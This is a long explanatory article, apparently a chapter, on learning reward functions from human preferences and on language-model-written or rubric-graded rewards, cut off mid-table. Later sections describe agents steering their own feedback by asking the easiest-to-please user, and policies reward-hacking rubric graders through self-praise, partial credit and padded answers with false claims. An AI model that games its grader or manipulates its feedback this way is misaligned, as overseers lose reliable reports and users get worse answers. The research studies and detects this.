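If two clips have the same total predicted reward, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A clip whose total is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose total is higher by 2.2 has a 90 per cent chance. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict each player's chance of winning.

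Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ ln P(A over B) + (1 − μ) ln P(B over A)]

Here μ is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". If the reward model assigned a probability of 90 per cent to the labeller's answer, that comparison adds 0.11 to the loss. At 50 per cent it adds 0.69, and at 1 per cent it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss most.

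### One comparison in Hungry Thirsty

Suppose a labeller watches two 200-step runs of the simulated animal, simplified here to keep the arithmetic short:

| Steps spent | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Not hungry, thirsty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

In A the animal never eats. The labeller prefers B. With the reward written as [a, b, c, d], in the same order as the columns, the answer means that

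60a + 60b + 80d > 200b, or 3a + 4d > 7b

One expert in Booth and colleagues' study wrote the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], which gives A a return of 60 and B a return of 38. A single answer preferring B contradicts this reward, because under the Bradley–Terry model a labeller who shared it would choose B about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. Comparing whole runs makes the labeller judge the total return, which the experts tended to overlook.

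However, many rewards fit the labeller's answer. Neither run contains a step on which the animal is thirsty but not hungry, so c could be 1 or −100. Adding the same number to all four values changes both returns equally, and doubling all four values keeps the returns in the same order. Quite different rewards also fit. With [0, −1, 0, 0], A scores −200 and B scores −60, as the answer requires. But the best policy for that reward is never to drink again after first becoming thirsty, because being hungry and thirsty has a reward of 0, and the animal would then never eat either.

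A second comparison rules this out. Suppose the labeller compares A with a run in which the animal is hungry and thirsty on all 200 steps. A labeller who cares only about hunger calls this a tie, and the reward model fits that label best when a = b. The first inequality then reduces to d > b. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the best policy in runs of fixed length, so the designer can set a and b to 0 and d to 1, which leaves [0, 0, c, 1]. Finding c requires further comparisons that include steps on which the animal has just eaten but become thirsty.

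*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure. Each choice between two outcomes divides the space of possible weights with a flat plane and rules out the weights on one side. The method finds a plane that cuts the remaining region roughly in half, then constructs two hypothetical outcomes whose comparison gives that plane. Ten exact halvings would leave about a thousandth of the original region. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the logarithm of the required precision.

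The method assumes every answer is correct, so if the labeller makes a mistake, it discards the true weights. Later answers can't reveal the mistake, because each plane passes through the region that is still possible, and either answer is consistent with the earlier ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wrong answer only makes the true weights less likely, and later answers can make them more likely again.

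### What Christiano and colleagues achieved

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games and let contractors judge clips one or two seconds long. The contractors had a short description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

With 700 human labels per robotics task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial labels computed from the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on that reward directly. This is probably because the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, and such a reward is easier to learn from.

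Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, agents improved in most games, but in Qbert they never learned to pass the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human labels beat the comparable agent trained on the game's score. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking, but labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

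The most convincing results are for behaviour that nobody had a reward formula for. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 of them in under an hour. They used 800 to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a driver in the game Enduro to keep level with other cars.

They also tested whether they needed to keep collecting labels throughout training. When all the labels came from the start, the reward model was trained only on the clumsy behaviour of early policies. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on forever. New labels help correct the reward model as the policy reaches new situations, but a policy that is optimised hard enough can still exploit the remaining errors.

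The core of the method has changed little. *PrefO2O* (2026) and *PrefMoE* (2026) both start from the same probability and loss, although *PrefMoE* replaces the single reward network with a mixture of several. Other losses exist, such as the one in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which rewards agreement with the labeller's ranking. *SP3O* (2026) trains the policy from preferences without a separate reward model. Most other work has tried to get more from each label.

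### Whole runs or short clips

Comparing whole runs shows how things turned out, but each comparison gives only one answer for all the steps. In the example above, run B contains 60 more steps of combined hunger and thirst than run A. Fitting the reward model to the answer therefore raises the reward for being both hungry and thirsty, along with the reward for being neither. Only further comparisons can separate the rewards for these two states.

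Short clips make it easier to locate what the labeller liked. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers, who had compared whole trajectories, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short. Going down to single frames would not have saved time, since it would have taken many more comparisons to reach the same result. Labellers need a moment to understand any scene, however short, and beyond that their time grows with the length of the clip. The researchers used the shortest clips for which understanding the scene no longer took up most of the labeller's time.

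Even short clips leave some ambiguity about the reward for each step. If two steps always appear together, a reward model that gives them 2 and 0 predicts the same choices as one that gives them 1 each. But the policy learns from the reward for each step. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the poor performance of existing methods to this mismatch. It updates the policy from estimates of how much better a whole segment was than expected, and reports better results than earlier methods on simulated robots.

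### Choosing which pairs to show

Choosing pairs at random is simple, but it wastes the labeller's time on many pairs. If every plausible reward favours the same clip, the label adds no information. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels and asked labellers to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This took little computation, but in some tasks it did worse than random choice. The models may disagree about a pair because it is odd or confusing, and labelling such a pair does not necessarily improve the policy.

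*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new pairs of trajectories instead of choosing among existing ones. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It draws several very different sets of weights from this distribution and computes the best trajectory for each. From these trajectories, it picks the pair whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

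The system also searches for an informative environment, for example by changing the road surfaces on a delivery route. In Hungry Thirsty, a comparison may expose a flawed reward only when food and water are in opposite corners.

Tung and colleagues tested this on simulated users in three tasks, measuring the correlation between the learned reward and the true one. After all the questions it reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for street navigation. They then recruited 25 people, who answered six questions per method in each of two tasks:

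| Method | Median correlation, table | Median correlation, navigation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories from the current best guess, with some random variation | 0.51 | 0.38 |

These are strong results for only six answers, although the difference between CRED and random trajectories on the table task was not statistically significant. The researchers told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The study therefore measured how well each method recovers an assigned preference, which is probably clearer than most people's own preferences. The designer also had to supply the right features, and the search through environments takes a lot of computation.

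A designer without such a system can at least vary the clips. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) collect trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, so the set contains several kinds of behaviour. *UBP2* (2026) instead has the agent search for informative clips as it explores.

### People or models as labellers

At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, 25,000 comparisons take a person between 21 and 35 hours. Some researchers therefore label the comparisons with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. The kind that needs the least compute only measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "open the door". Summing these scores over a clip takes little effort, but the resulting labels are poor because the model gives similar scores to two pictures of a hand near a handle.

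*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources. The cheap model labels every pair, and the system compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. The system keeps the label if the two roughly agree, and reverses it if the reward model gives it a probability below about 1 in 1,000. It sends a selection of the pairs in between to a better labeller, either a person or a large vision-language model, and also uses those labels to improve the cheap model.

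On eight simulated manipulation tasks, this approach matched PEBBLE, an established method, with 50 to 80 per cent fewer expensive labels. When the researchers reused a cheap model that they had already adapted to a related task, it needed 75 to 90 per cent fewer. Rewards taken directly from the cheap models, without any expensive labels, failed on these tasks. The reversal rule is risky because a reward model that is confidently wrong will reverse correct labels and then learn from the reversed labels.

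Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the large model. It took about 5 seconds per question, no faster than a person, while the smaller model took under 0.009 seconds. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so newer models may compare differently.

A labeller can also rank several clips at once, as the vision-language model does in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026). The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices:

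P(A, then B, then C) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B) + e^R(C)) × e^R(B) / (e^R(B) + e^R(C))

Ranking four clips gives six pairwise comparisons, but a labeller who misjudges one clip can get several of them wrong at once. The labeller also needs to see everything the reward depends on, as the example of the hidden battery gauge showed.

### What a preference expresses

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is often wrong. It describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward, but most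 people would presumably still choose the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. For a task without chance events, they define the regret of a clip as

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best return available from a state. The preference probability keeps its form, but the difference in regret replaces the difference in reward:

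P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A)))

The same disagreement arises in Hungry Thirsty. Suppose a hungry animal stands at the water, three steps from the food. In one clip it drinks three times, and in another it walks to the food. Both clips earn zero under the true objective, so the summed-reward model predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. The regret model predicts a preference for the walk, because it leaves the animal in a better position, at the food.

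To see which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on choices that the models had not seen, and converts it to a typical probability (a geometric mean) for the choice that people made:

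| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts people's preferences better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicts them well. Both models learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving when given about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with fewer. It did so even though the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random.

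This does not show what people do in general, because the study used one game and the participants had learned its rewards beforehand. Instructions may also matter. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which is close to asking for summed reward, and Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either summed reward or regret. The regret model also has practical drawbacks, since it assumes that labellers can recognise good decisions, and training requires an estimate of V for each candidate reward. *SP3O* uses a model between the two, which adds an estimate of future value to the rewards in the clip.

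Choosing the wrong model need not be disastrous. Suppose people follow regret exactly and there are no chance events, but the designer assumes summed reward. The choices then fit perfectly if each step's learned reward is

r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, without discounting and with V as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. However, the fit leaves an additive constant undetermined. For example, adding 2 to the reward at every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But if the true reward is −1 per step and the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, the agent now earns +1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues had this problem in their experiments. They prove that the regret model avoids it, given unlimited comparisons that follow regret. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by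 removing early endings from their tasks.

Another way to avoid the dispute is to compare complete runs from the same starting state. Knox and colleagues show that the two models then agree if the task is deterministic. However, the clips are longer, and the comparisons give less information about individual steps.

### Labellers who slip or disagree

A tired labeller sometimes presses the wrong key, however obvious the answer. The plain Bradley–Terry model treats such a slip as almost impossible. If the learned reward favours A by 22, a label for B adds 22 to the loss, as much as 32 comparisons in which the model has no idea. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random:

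P′(A over B) = 0.9 × P(A over B) + 0.05

No answer can then have a probability below 5 per cent, so a mistaken label adds at most 3.0 to the loss. In Atari games, training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer artificial labels. The researchers suggest that mistakes, differences between contractors and uneven working hours may explain why the human labels were less useful.

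Disagreement is harder to deal with because every answer may be sincere. Suppose three passengers rank three rides:

| Passenger | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fast | Smooth | Cheap |
| Second | Smooth | Cheap | Fast |
| Third | Cheap | Fast | Smooth |

Two of the three people prefer the fast ride to the smooth one, two prefer the smooth ride to the cheap one, and two prefer the cheap ride to the fast one. No reward can reproduce these majorities, because fast would have to score above smooth, smooth above cheap, and cheap above fast. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers gives the rides equal rewards and predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is two to one. A single person can produce the same cycle by always choosing the ride that is better on two out of three qualities.

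In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) avoid the single score. They assume a known margin M(x, y), which is positive when x is preferable to y, and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. With the three rides, this policy offers each a third of the time, so it wins exactly as often as it loses against any one ride.

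Earlier work of this kind covered only tasks with a fixed number of steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that in tasks that never end, the agent can choose well from the current state alone. They also give an exact method that is practical for small problems. For a problem the size of the small Hungry Thirsty grid, with 64 states and 6 actions, the method solves a linear program with 449 variables, although there are about 10⁵⁰ policies that pick one fixed action in each state. For larger problems they use an approximate method, which they tested with neural networks on 13 tasks.

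The proofs require that each such fixed policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. Hungry Thirsty fails this condition because an animal that never moves stays where it began. The margin also compares single steps, so a labeller's judgement of a whole run cannot be used directly. Rotating between three rides gives each passenger their least favourite a third of the time, and the designer should decide deliberately whether that is fair.

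### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

A reward model can predict every label correctly by relying on a feature that merely correlates with what the labeller wants. If the food is in the top-left corner in every clip, a model that rewards the animal for being in that corner predicts the labeller's choices about as well as one that rewards it for not being hungry. An agent trained with the first model learns to sit in the corner, which looks correct until somebody moves the food. More comparisons from the same layout increase the reward model's confidence without correcting the mistake.

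Clips from several layouts would distinguish between the two explanations. Another approach, used in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), is to have the labeller give a reason for each choice and train the reward model on both. A reason such as "it ate more" is evidence against the corner explanation, even when the clips fit both explanations. This relies on labellers knowing why they chose as they did. If the designer already has a rough formula that names the right features, comparisons can instead be used to correct that formula, which leaves less room for accidental features.

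### Agents that influence their own feedback

Christiano and colleagues found that labels need to keep arriving during training. But if the agent's behaviour affects the labels, and the labels determine its reward, the agent may be able to choose its own goal. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this using the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. A child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one.

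If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother because banker is the easier goal, and it learns nothing from her answer. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward it expects to learn. They show that such an agent may follow a policy that is certain to be worse under every reward it might learn, if doing so steers the learning towards an easier reward.

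An agent can still manipulate a learning process that it cannot rig. Suppose an agent will play white at chess if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable by the formal definition. The agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

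The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. The right reward then depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's history serves as evidence about those facts:

P(reward | history) = Σ P(reward | world) × P(world | history), summed over all possible worlds

The child's case meets this condition if its parents always agree, because the child then learns the same fact whichever parent it asks.

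In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent probably had little incentive to influence the labels. In the Atari games the discount factor was 0.99, so rewards more than a few hundred steps ahead hardly counted, and new labels took much longer than that to change the reward model. An agent that plans over weeks while its users keep correcting it would gain much more from influencing the labels. It could do so without deceiving anyone, by asking for feedback from whichever user is easiest to please.

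As a general remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, so that the agent's real actions cannot change its goal. The designer needs a default policy that draws out useful feedback and a model of how people would have responded to it. A poor model would bring back the errors that the comparisons were meant to remove.

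## Rewards written or graded by language models

Learning a reward from comparisons takes hundreds or thousands of labels, and usually a running agent to produce the clips being compared. Many designers would find it easier to describe what they want in a paragraph. A language model can turn that description into a reward in two ways. It can write the reward function as code, which suits simulated robots and patients, whose states are numbers. Or it can read and grade what the agent produces, which suits tasks such as giving medical advice, where no ordinary program can distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

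### Generating reward code in a loop

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trace the standard method to Eureka, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA that appeared in 2023. It works in a loop:

1. The designer describes the task in words and supplies the simulator's source code, which tells the language model what variables exist.
2. The language model writes several candidate reward functions.
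3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each candidate.
4. A program scores the trained agents and summarises how each part of the reward changed during training.
5. The language model reads the summary and revises the best candidate, and the loop returns to step 3.

The fourth step needs a way to score the agents. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that Eureka's user has to supply this scoring method. For Hungry Thirsty, the user would have to tell Eureka to count the steps without hunger, which is the true objective. Eureka can then search for a reward that is easier to learn from, but it does not help a designer who cannot say what success is.

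Cardenoso and Caarls built a system, LEARN-Opt, that removes this requirement. A language model reads the task description and writes three small programs, each of which measures the agents' behaviour and ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt then chooses the best candidate by a vote across the three programs. The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to opening a cabinet, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano.

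On average, the rewards from both systems did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the default on three tasks, but the researchers picked it out using measures they had written themselves, such as running speed. A designer without such a measure would not know which reward to keep. A larger model would not necessarily help, since Cardenoso and Caarls report that low-cost models can find rewards as good as or better than those from larger models.

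### Letting the model watch the agent

Even a correct measure of success can fail to record how the agent succeeded. Lee and colleagues asked for a reward that would teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead. Because the package reached the target, the summary contained no failure for the language model to correct.

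Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, has a vision-language model watch videos of the trained agents. It first splits the instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, it gives every subtask a score from 0 to 1 with a written reason, and it uses the recurring complaints to revise both the subtasks and the code. In one round, the robot was leaning its chest on the package instead of using its hands. The model noted the weak hand contact and changed the reward for moving the package forward to

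forward reward = speed term × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand is off the package, the product is zero no matter how fast the package moves. A weighted sum would still have rewarded the robot for pushing the package with its chest.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks, with GPT-5 writing the rewards. A different model, GPT-4.1, watched videos of the final agents and rated how well they followed the instructions. The table gives that rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the share of attempts that reached the goal:

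| Reward | Tabletop, follows instructions | Tabletop, success | Humanoid, follows instructions | Humanoid, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On two of the harder tasks, the researchers added the system's parts to Eureka one at a time. Letting Eureka continue from its best earlier agent raised the rating only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the videos raised it to 0.82.

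The comparison somewhat favours the Reward Design Agent, because its training loop and the final rating both rely on a model's assessment of a video. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 miss the same faults, neither the loop nor the rating will reveal them. The success rates do not have this problem, and on the humanoid tasks they show no advantage for the agent over Eureka.

The loop also requires many training runs. One humanoid reward takes 40, with eight candidates in each of five rounds. On the two harder tasks, cutting the candidates from eight to one reduced success from 1.0 to 0.20. Some faults remained after revision. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from ever throwing it.

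### Fitting a reward without running the environment

Forty training runs may be practical in a fast simulator, but not on a hospital ward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that designs a reward without running the environment. It splits the work into choosing what to measure and deciding how much each measurement matters.

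In the first stage, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list objectives, discard those that cannot be measured from the available observations, and write a short program, called a feature, for each of the rest. They also estimate the lowest and highest totals each feature could reach over a run.

In the second stage, EARS invents trajectories. An imagined trajectory is only a list of feature totals, drawn at random from the estimated ranges. Suppose the features for insulin treatment are hours with unhealthy blood glucose and units of insulin used:

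| | Unhealthy hours | Units of insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 100 | 600 |
| Patient B | 60 | 660 |

A labeller who prefers B's outcome judges 40 unhealthy hours to be worse than 60 units of insulin, so one unhealthy hour is worse than 1.5 units. If the next pair sets 40 hours against 120 units and the labeller prefers to save the insulin, one unhealthy hour is less bad than 3 units. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of the features, and answers like these narrow down the weights.

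EARS picks pairs of trajectories whose ranking depends on which of the still-possible weights are used, as some methods do with clips. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. The labeller can be a person or, as in the main test, a language model given the designer's description of the task. The model answers each question three times, and EARS takes the majority answer.

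Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on Pan and colleagues' pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, with two different true rewards for each. The alternative was direct prompting, in which the same model, Gemini 3, reads the same description and writes the reward function in one go. To imitate what a careful person might write, another language model filled in a template from a summary of the true reward. The scores measure how far the new reward and the true reward agree on the ranking of 500 real trajectories, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Each is an average over three runs:

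| True reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risk and insulin use | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Pandemic: without the political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic: average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and gentle driving | 0.27 | about 0 |

On the first insulin reward, direct prompting scored low even when the objective was described in detail. It scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one, and 0.21 with a very detailed one based on the true reward's code. EARS scored 0.84 with the very detailed description. The direct prompting scores varied a lot between runs, so the differences among them mean little, but all three are far below the EARS score.

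One possible reason is that an insulin run lasts 5,760 steps. If a model writes a penalty of 1 per step for poor glucose control and 1,000 for death, dying early can bring a smaller total penalty than surviving the whole run with poor control. Comparing totals for whole runs, as EARS does, makes this mistake easier to avoid. The experiments do not test this explanation.

In the last traffic case, EARS did worse than direct prompting, and neither did well. Even with the detailed description, EARS reached only 0.20 there, and 0.32 on the pandemic reward that includes political cost. If the proposed features leave out something the true reward depends on, no choice of weights can put it back. The features matter a great deal in the other direction too. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the raw observations as features, agreement on the two insulin rewards fell from 0.74 and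 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. (These figures come from a separate test with 2,000 simulated preferences.)

EARS also did well when the true reward supplied the labels, needing far fewer of them than a standard reward model trained on real trajectories. But the true reward cannot score imagined trajectories, so the researchers first fitted a version of it that could, using the same 500 trajectories on which they later measured agreement. This probably overstates EARS's performance in this test, but it does not affect the results in the table.

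Nobody trained an agent on these rewards, which is the larger gap in the evidence. The 500 trajectories came from agents learning from the true reward, so they may include few of the odd behaviours that an agent trained on the EARS reward would discover. Human labellers have not tried the method either, and they may struggle to judge imagined runs that could never happen.

### Grading answers against a rubric

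For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can check a language model's work and supply the reward. For a medical question it usually cannot. Developers therefore write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for that particular question, and have a second language model decide which criteria the answer meets:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it.

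Suppose a patient asks how to prepare for a blood test, and the trained model replies: "Don't eat beforehand, and ask your doctor about your usual medicines."

| Criterion | Weight | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to fast and gives the number of hours | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Says to ask about regular medicines | 4 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met |
| Score | | 0.6 | 1.0 |

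The answer gains 0.4 from the lenient grader by meeting half of a compound criterion. What this does to training depends on the other answers. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same question and reinforces each one according to

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four answers all meet the other criteria, but two mention fasting without giving the hours and two do not mention fasting. The strict grader gives every answer 0.6, so the model does not change. The lenient grader gives 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, and the algorithm reinforces the first two answers (+1) and discourages the others (−1). The model learns to mention fasting but not to give the hours, because an answer that includes them also scores 1.0.

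### Graders that misjudge a criterion

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a model's progress comes from mistakes like this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

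At regular points in training, the researchers took the criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy, according to its grader, and calculated the share by weight that all three panel members rejected:

| Grader during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

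Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of all medical criteria. The two figures have different bases, but they suggest that a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how safe it is to use as a reward, because training pushes the model towards answers that the grader gets wrong.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

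Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36 per cent, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, as in the blood-test example. In 35 per cent, the grader gave credit for something the answer implied but did not state. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

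Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when such hacking starts. Real graders have many biases at once, so the researchers planted one bias at a time:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer contains the planted feature, otherwise 0)

Each bias favored a set of words, a layout, a phrase of blessing, or the model's praise for its own answer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. It exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

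The researchers dated the start of hacking from the first step at which the bonus made up a substantial part of the reward and the feature was common in high-scoring answers. They also looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and compared the odds of finding the feature in good answers with the odds in poor ones. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
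|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the model learned to exploit a grader's bias sooner when the feature the grader favored tended to accompany good answers, presumably because training was already reinforcing those answers for other reasons. Six runs of one small model are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, though, a short trial run is weak evidence that a grader is safe, because self-praise caused no visible trouble for more than 400 steps.

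Training with the self-praise bias lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with late ones. Without being told about the bias, it found all six cases of hacking and dated them to within about 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three.

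### Rubrics that omit what matters

Now suppose the grader judges every criterion in the rubric correctly. The model's answer to the blood-test question gives the right number of hours to fast, mentions medicines and uses plain language, so it scores 1.0. If the model then adds four paragraphs on the history of blood testing, with one false statement about what the results mean, the answer still scores 1.0 because the rubric has no criterion for relevance or truth. A stronger grader cannot help, because it would apply the same criteria and give the same score.

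Mahmoud and colleagues found this in practice. They took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the three-model panel compare its answers with those of the original, untrained model. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training had changed the answers as follows:

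| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

This result is less surprising given that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should contain. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

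This evidence is correlational, and the judges that preferred the original model were also language models. But Wang and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour long answers, so a length bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter ones.

A stronger grader reduced the damage. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak grader, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The weak grader's mistakes roughly account for those differences. The remaining declines came mostly from flaws in the rubric, though the strong grader also made some mistakes.

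### Randomly dropping criteria

Every criterion in a rubric normally counts at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one of them always raises the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the score at each step, keeping at least three. It grades all answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable.

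On average, this does not change which answers training favours. It does make some rewards noisier than others. If the algorithm keeps each criterion with probability 1 − f, the variance in an answer's advantage over its group is

f(1 − f) × Σ (weight × lead on that criterion)²

Suppose f is 0.5 and two answers are both 4 points ahead of their group. The variance is 0.25 × 4² = 4 for the answer whose lead comes from one criterion, and 0.25 × 4 × 1² = 1 for the answer that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. Training should therefore progress more slowly towards tricks that satisfy a single criterion than towards answers that are better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition and do not claim to have shown it.

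They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows its scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, as percentages. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
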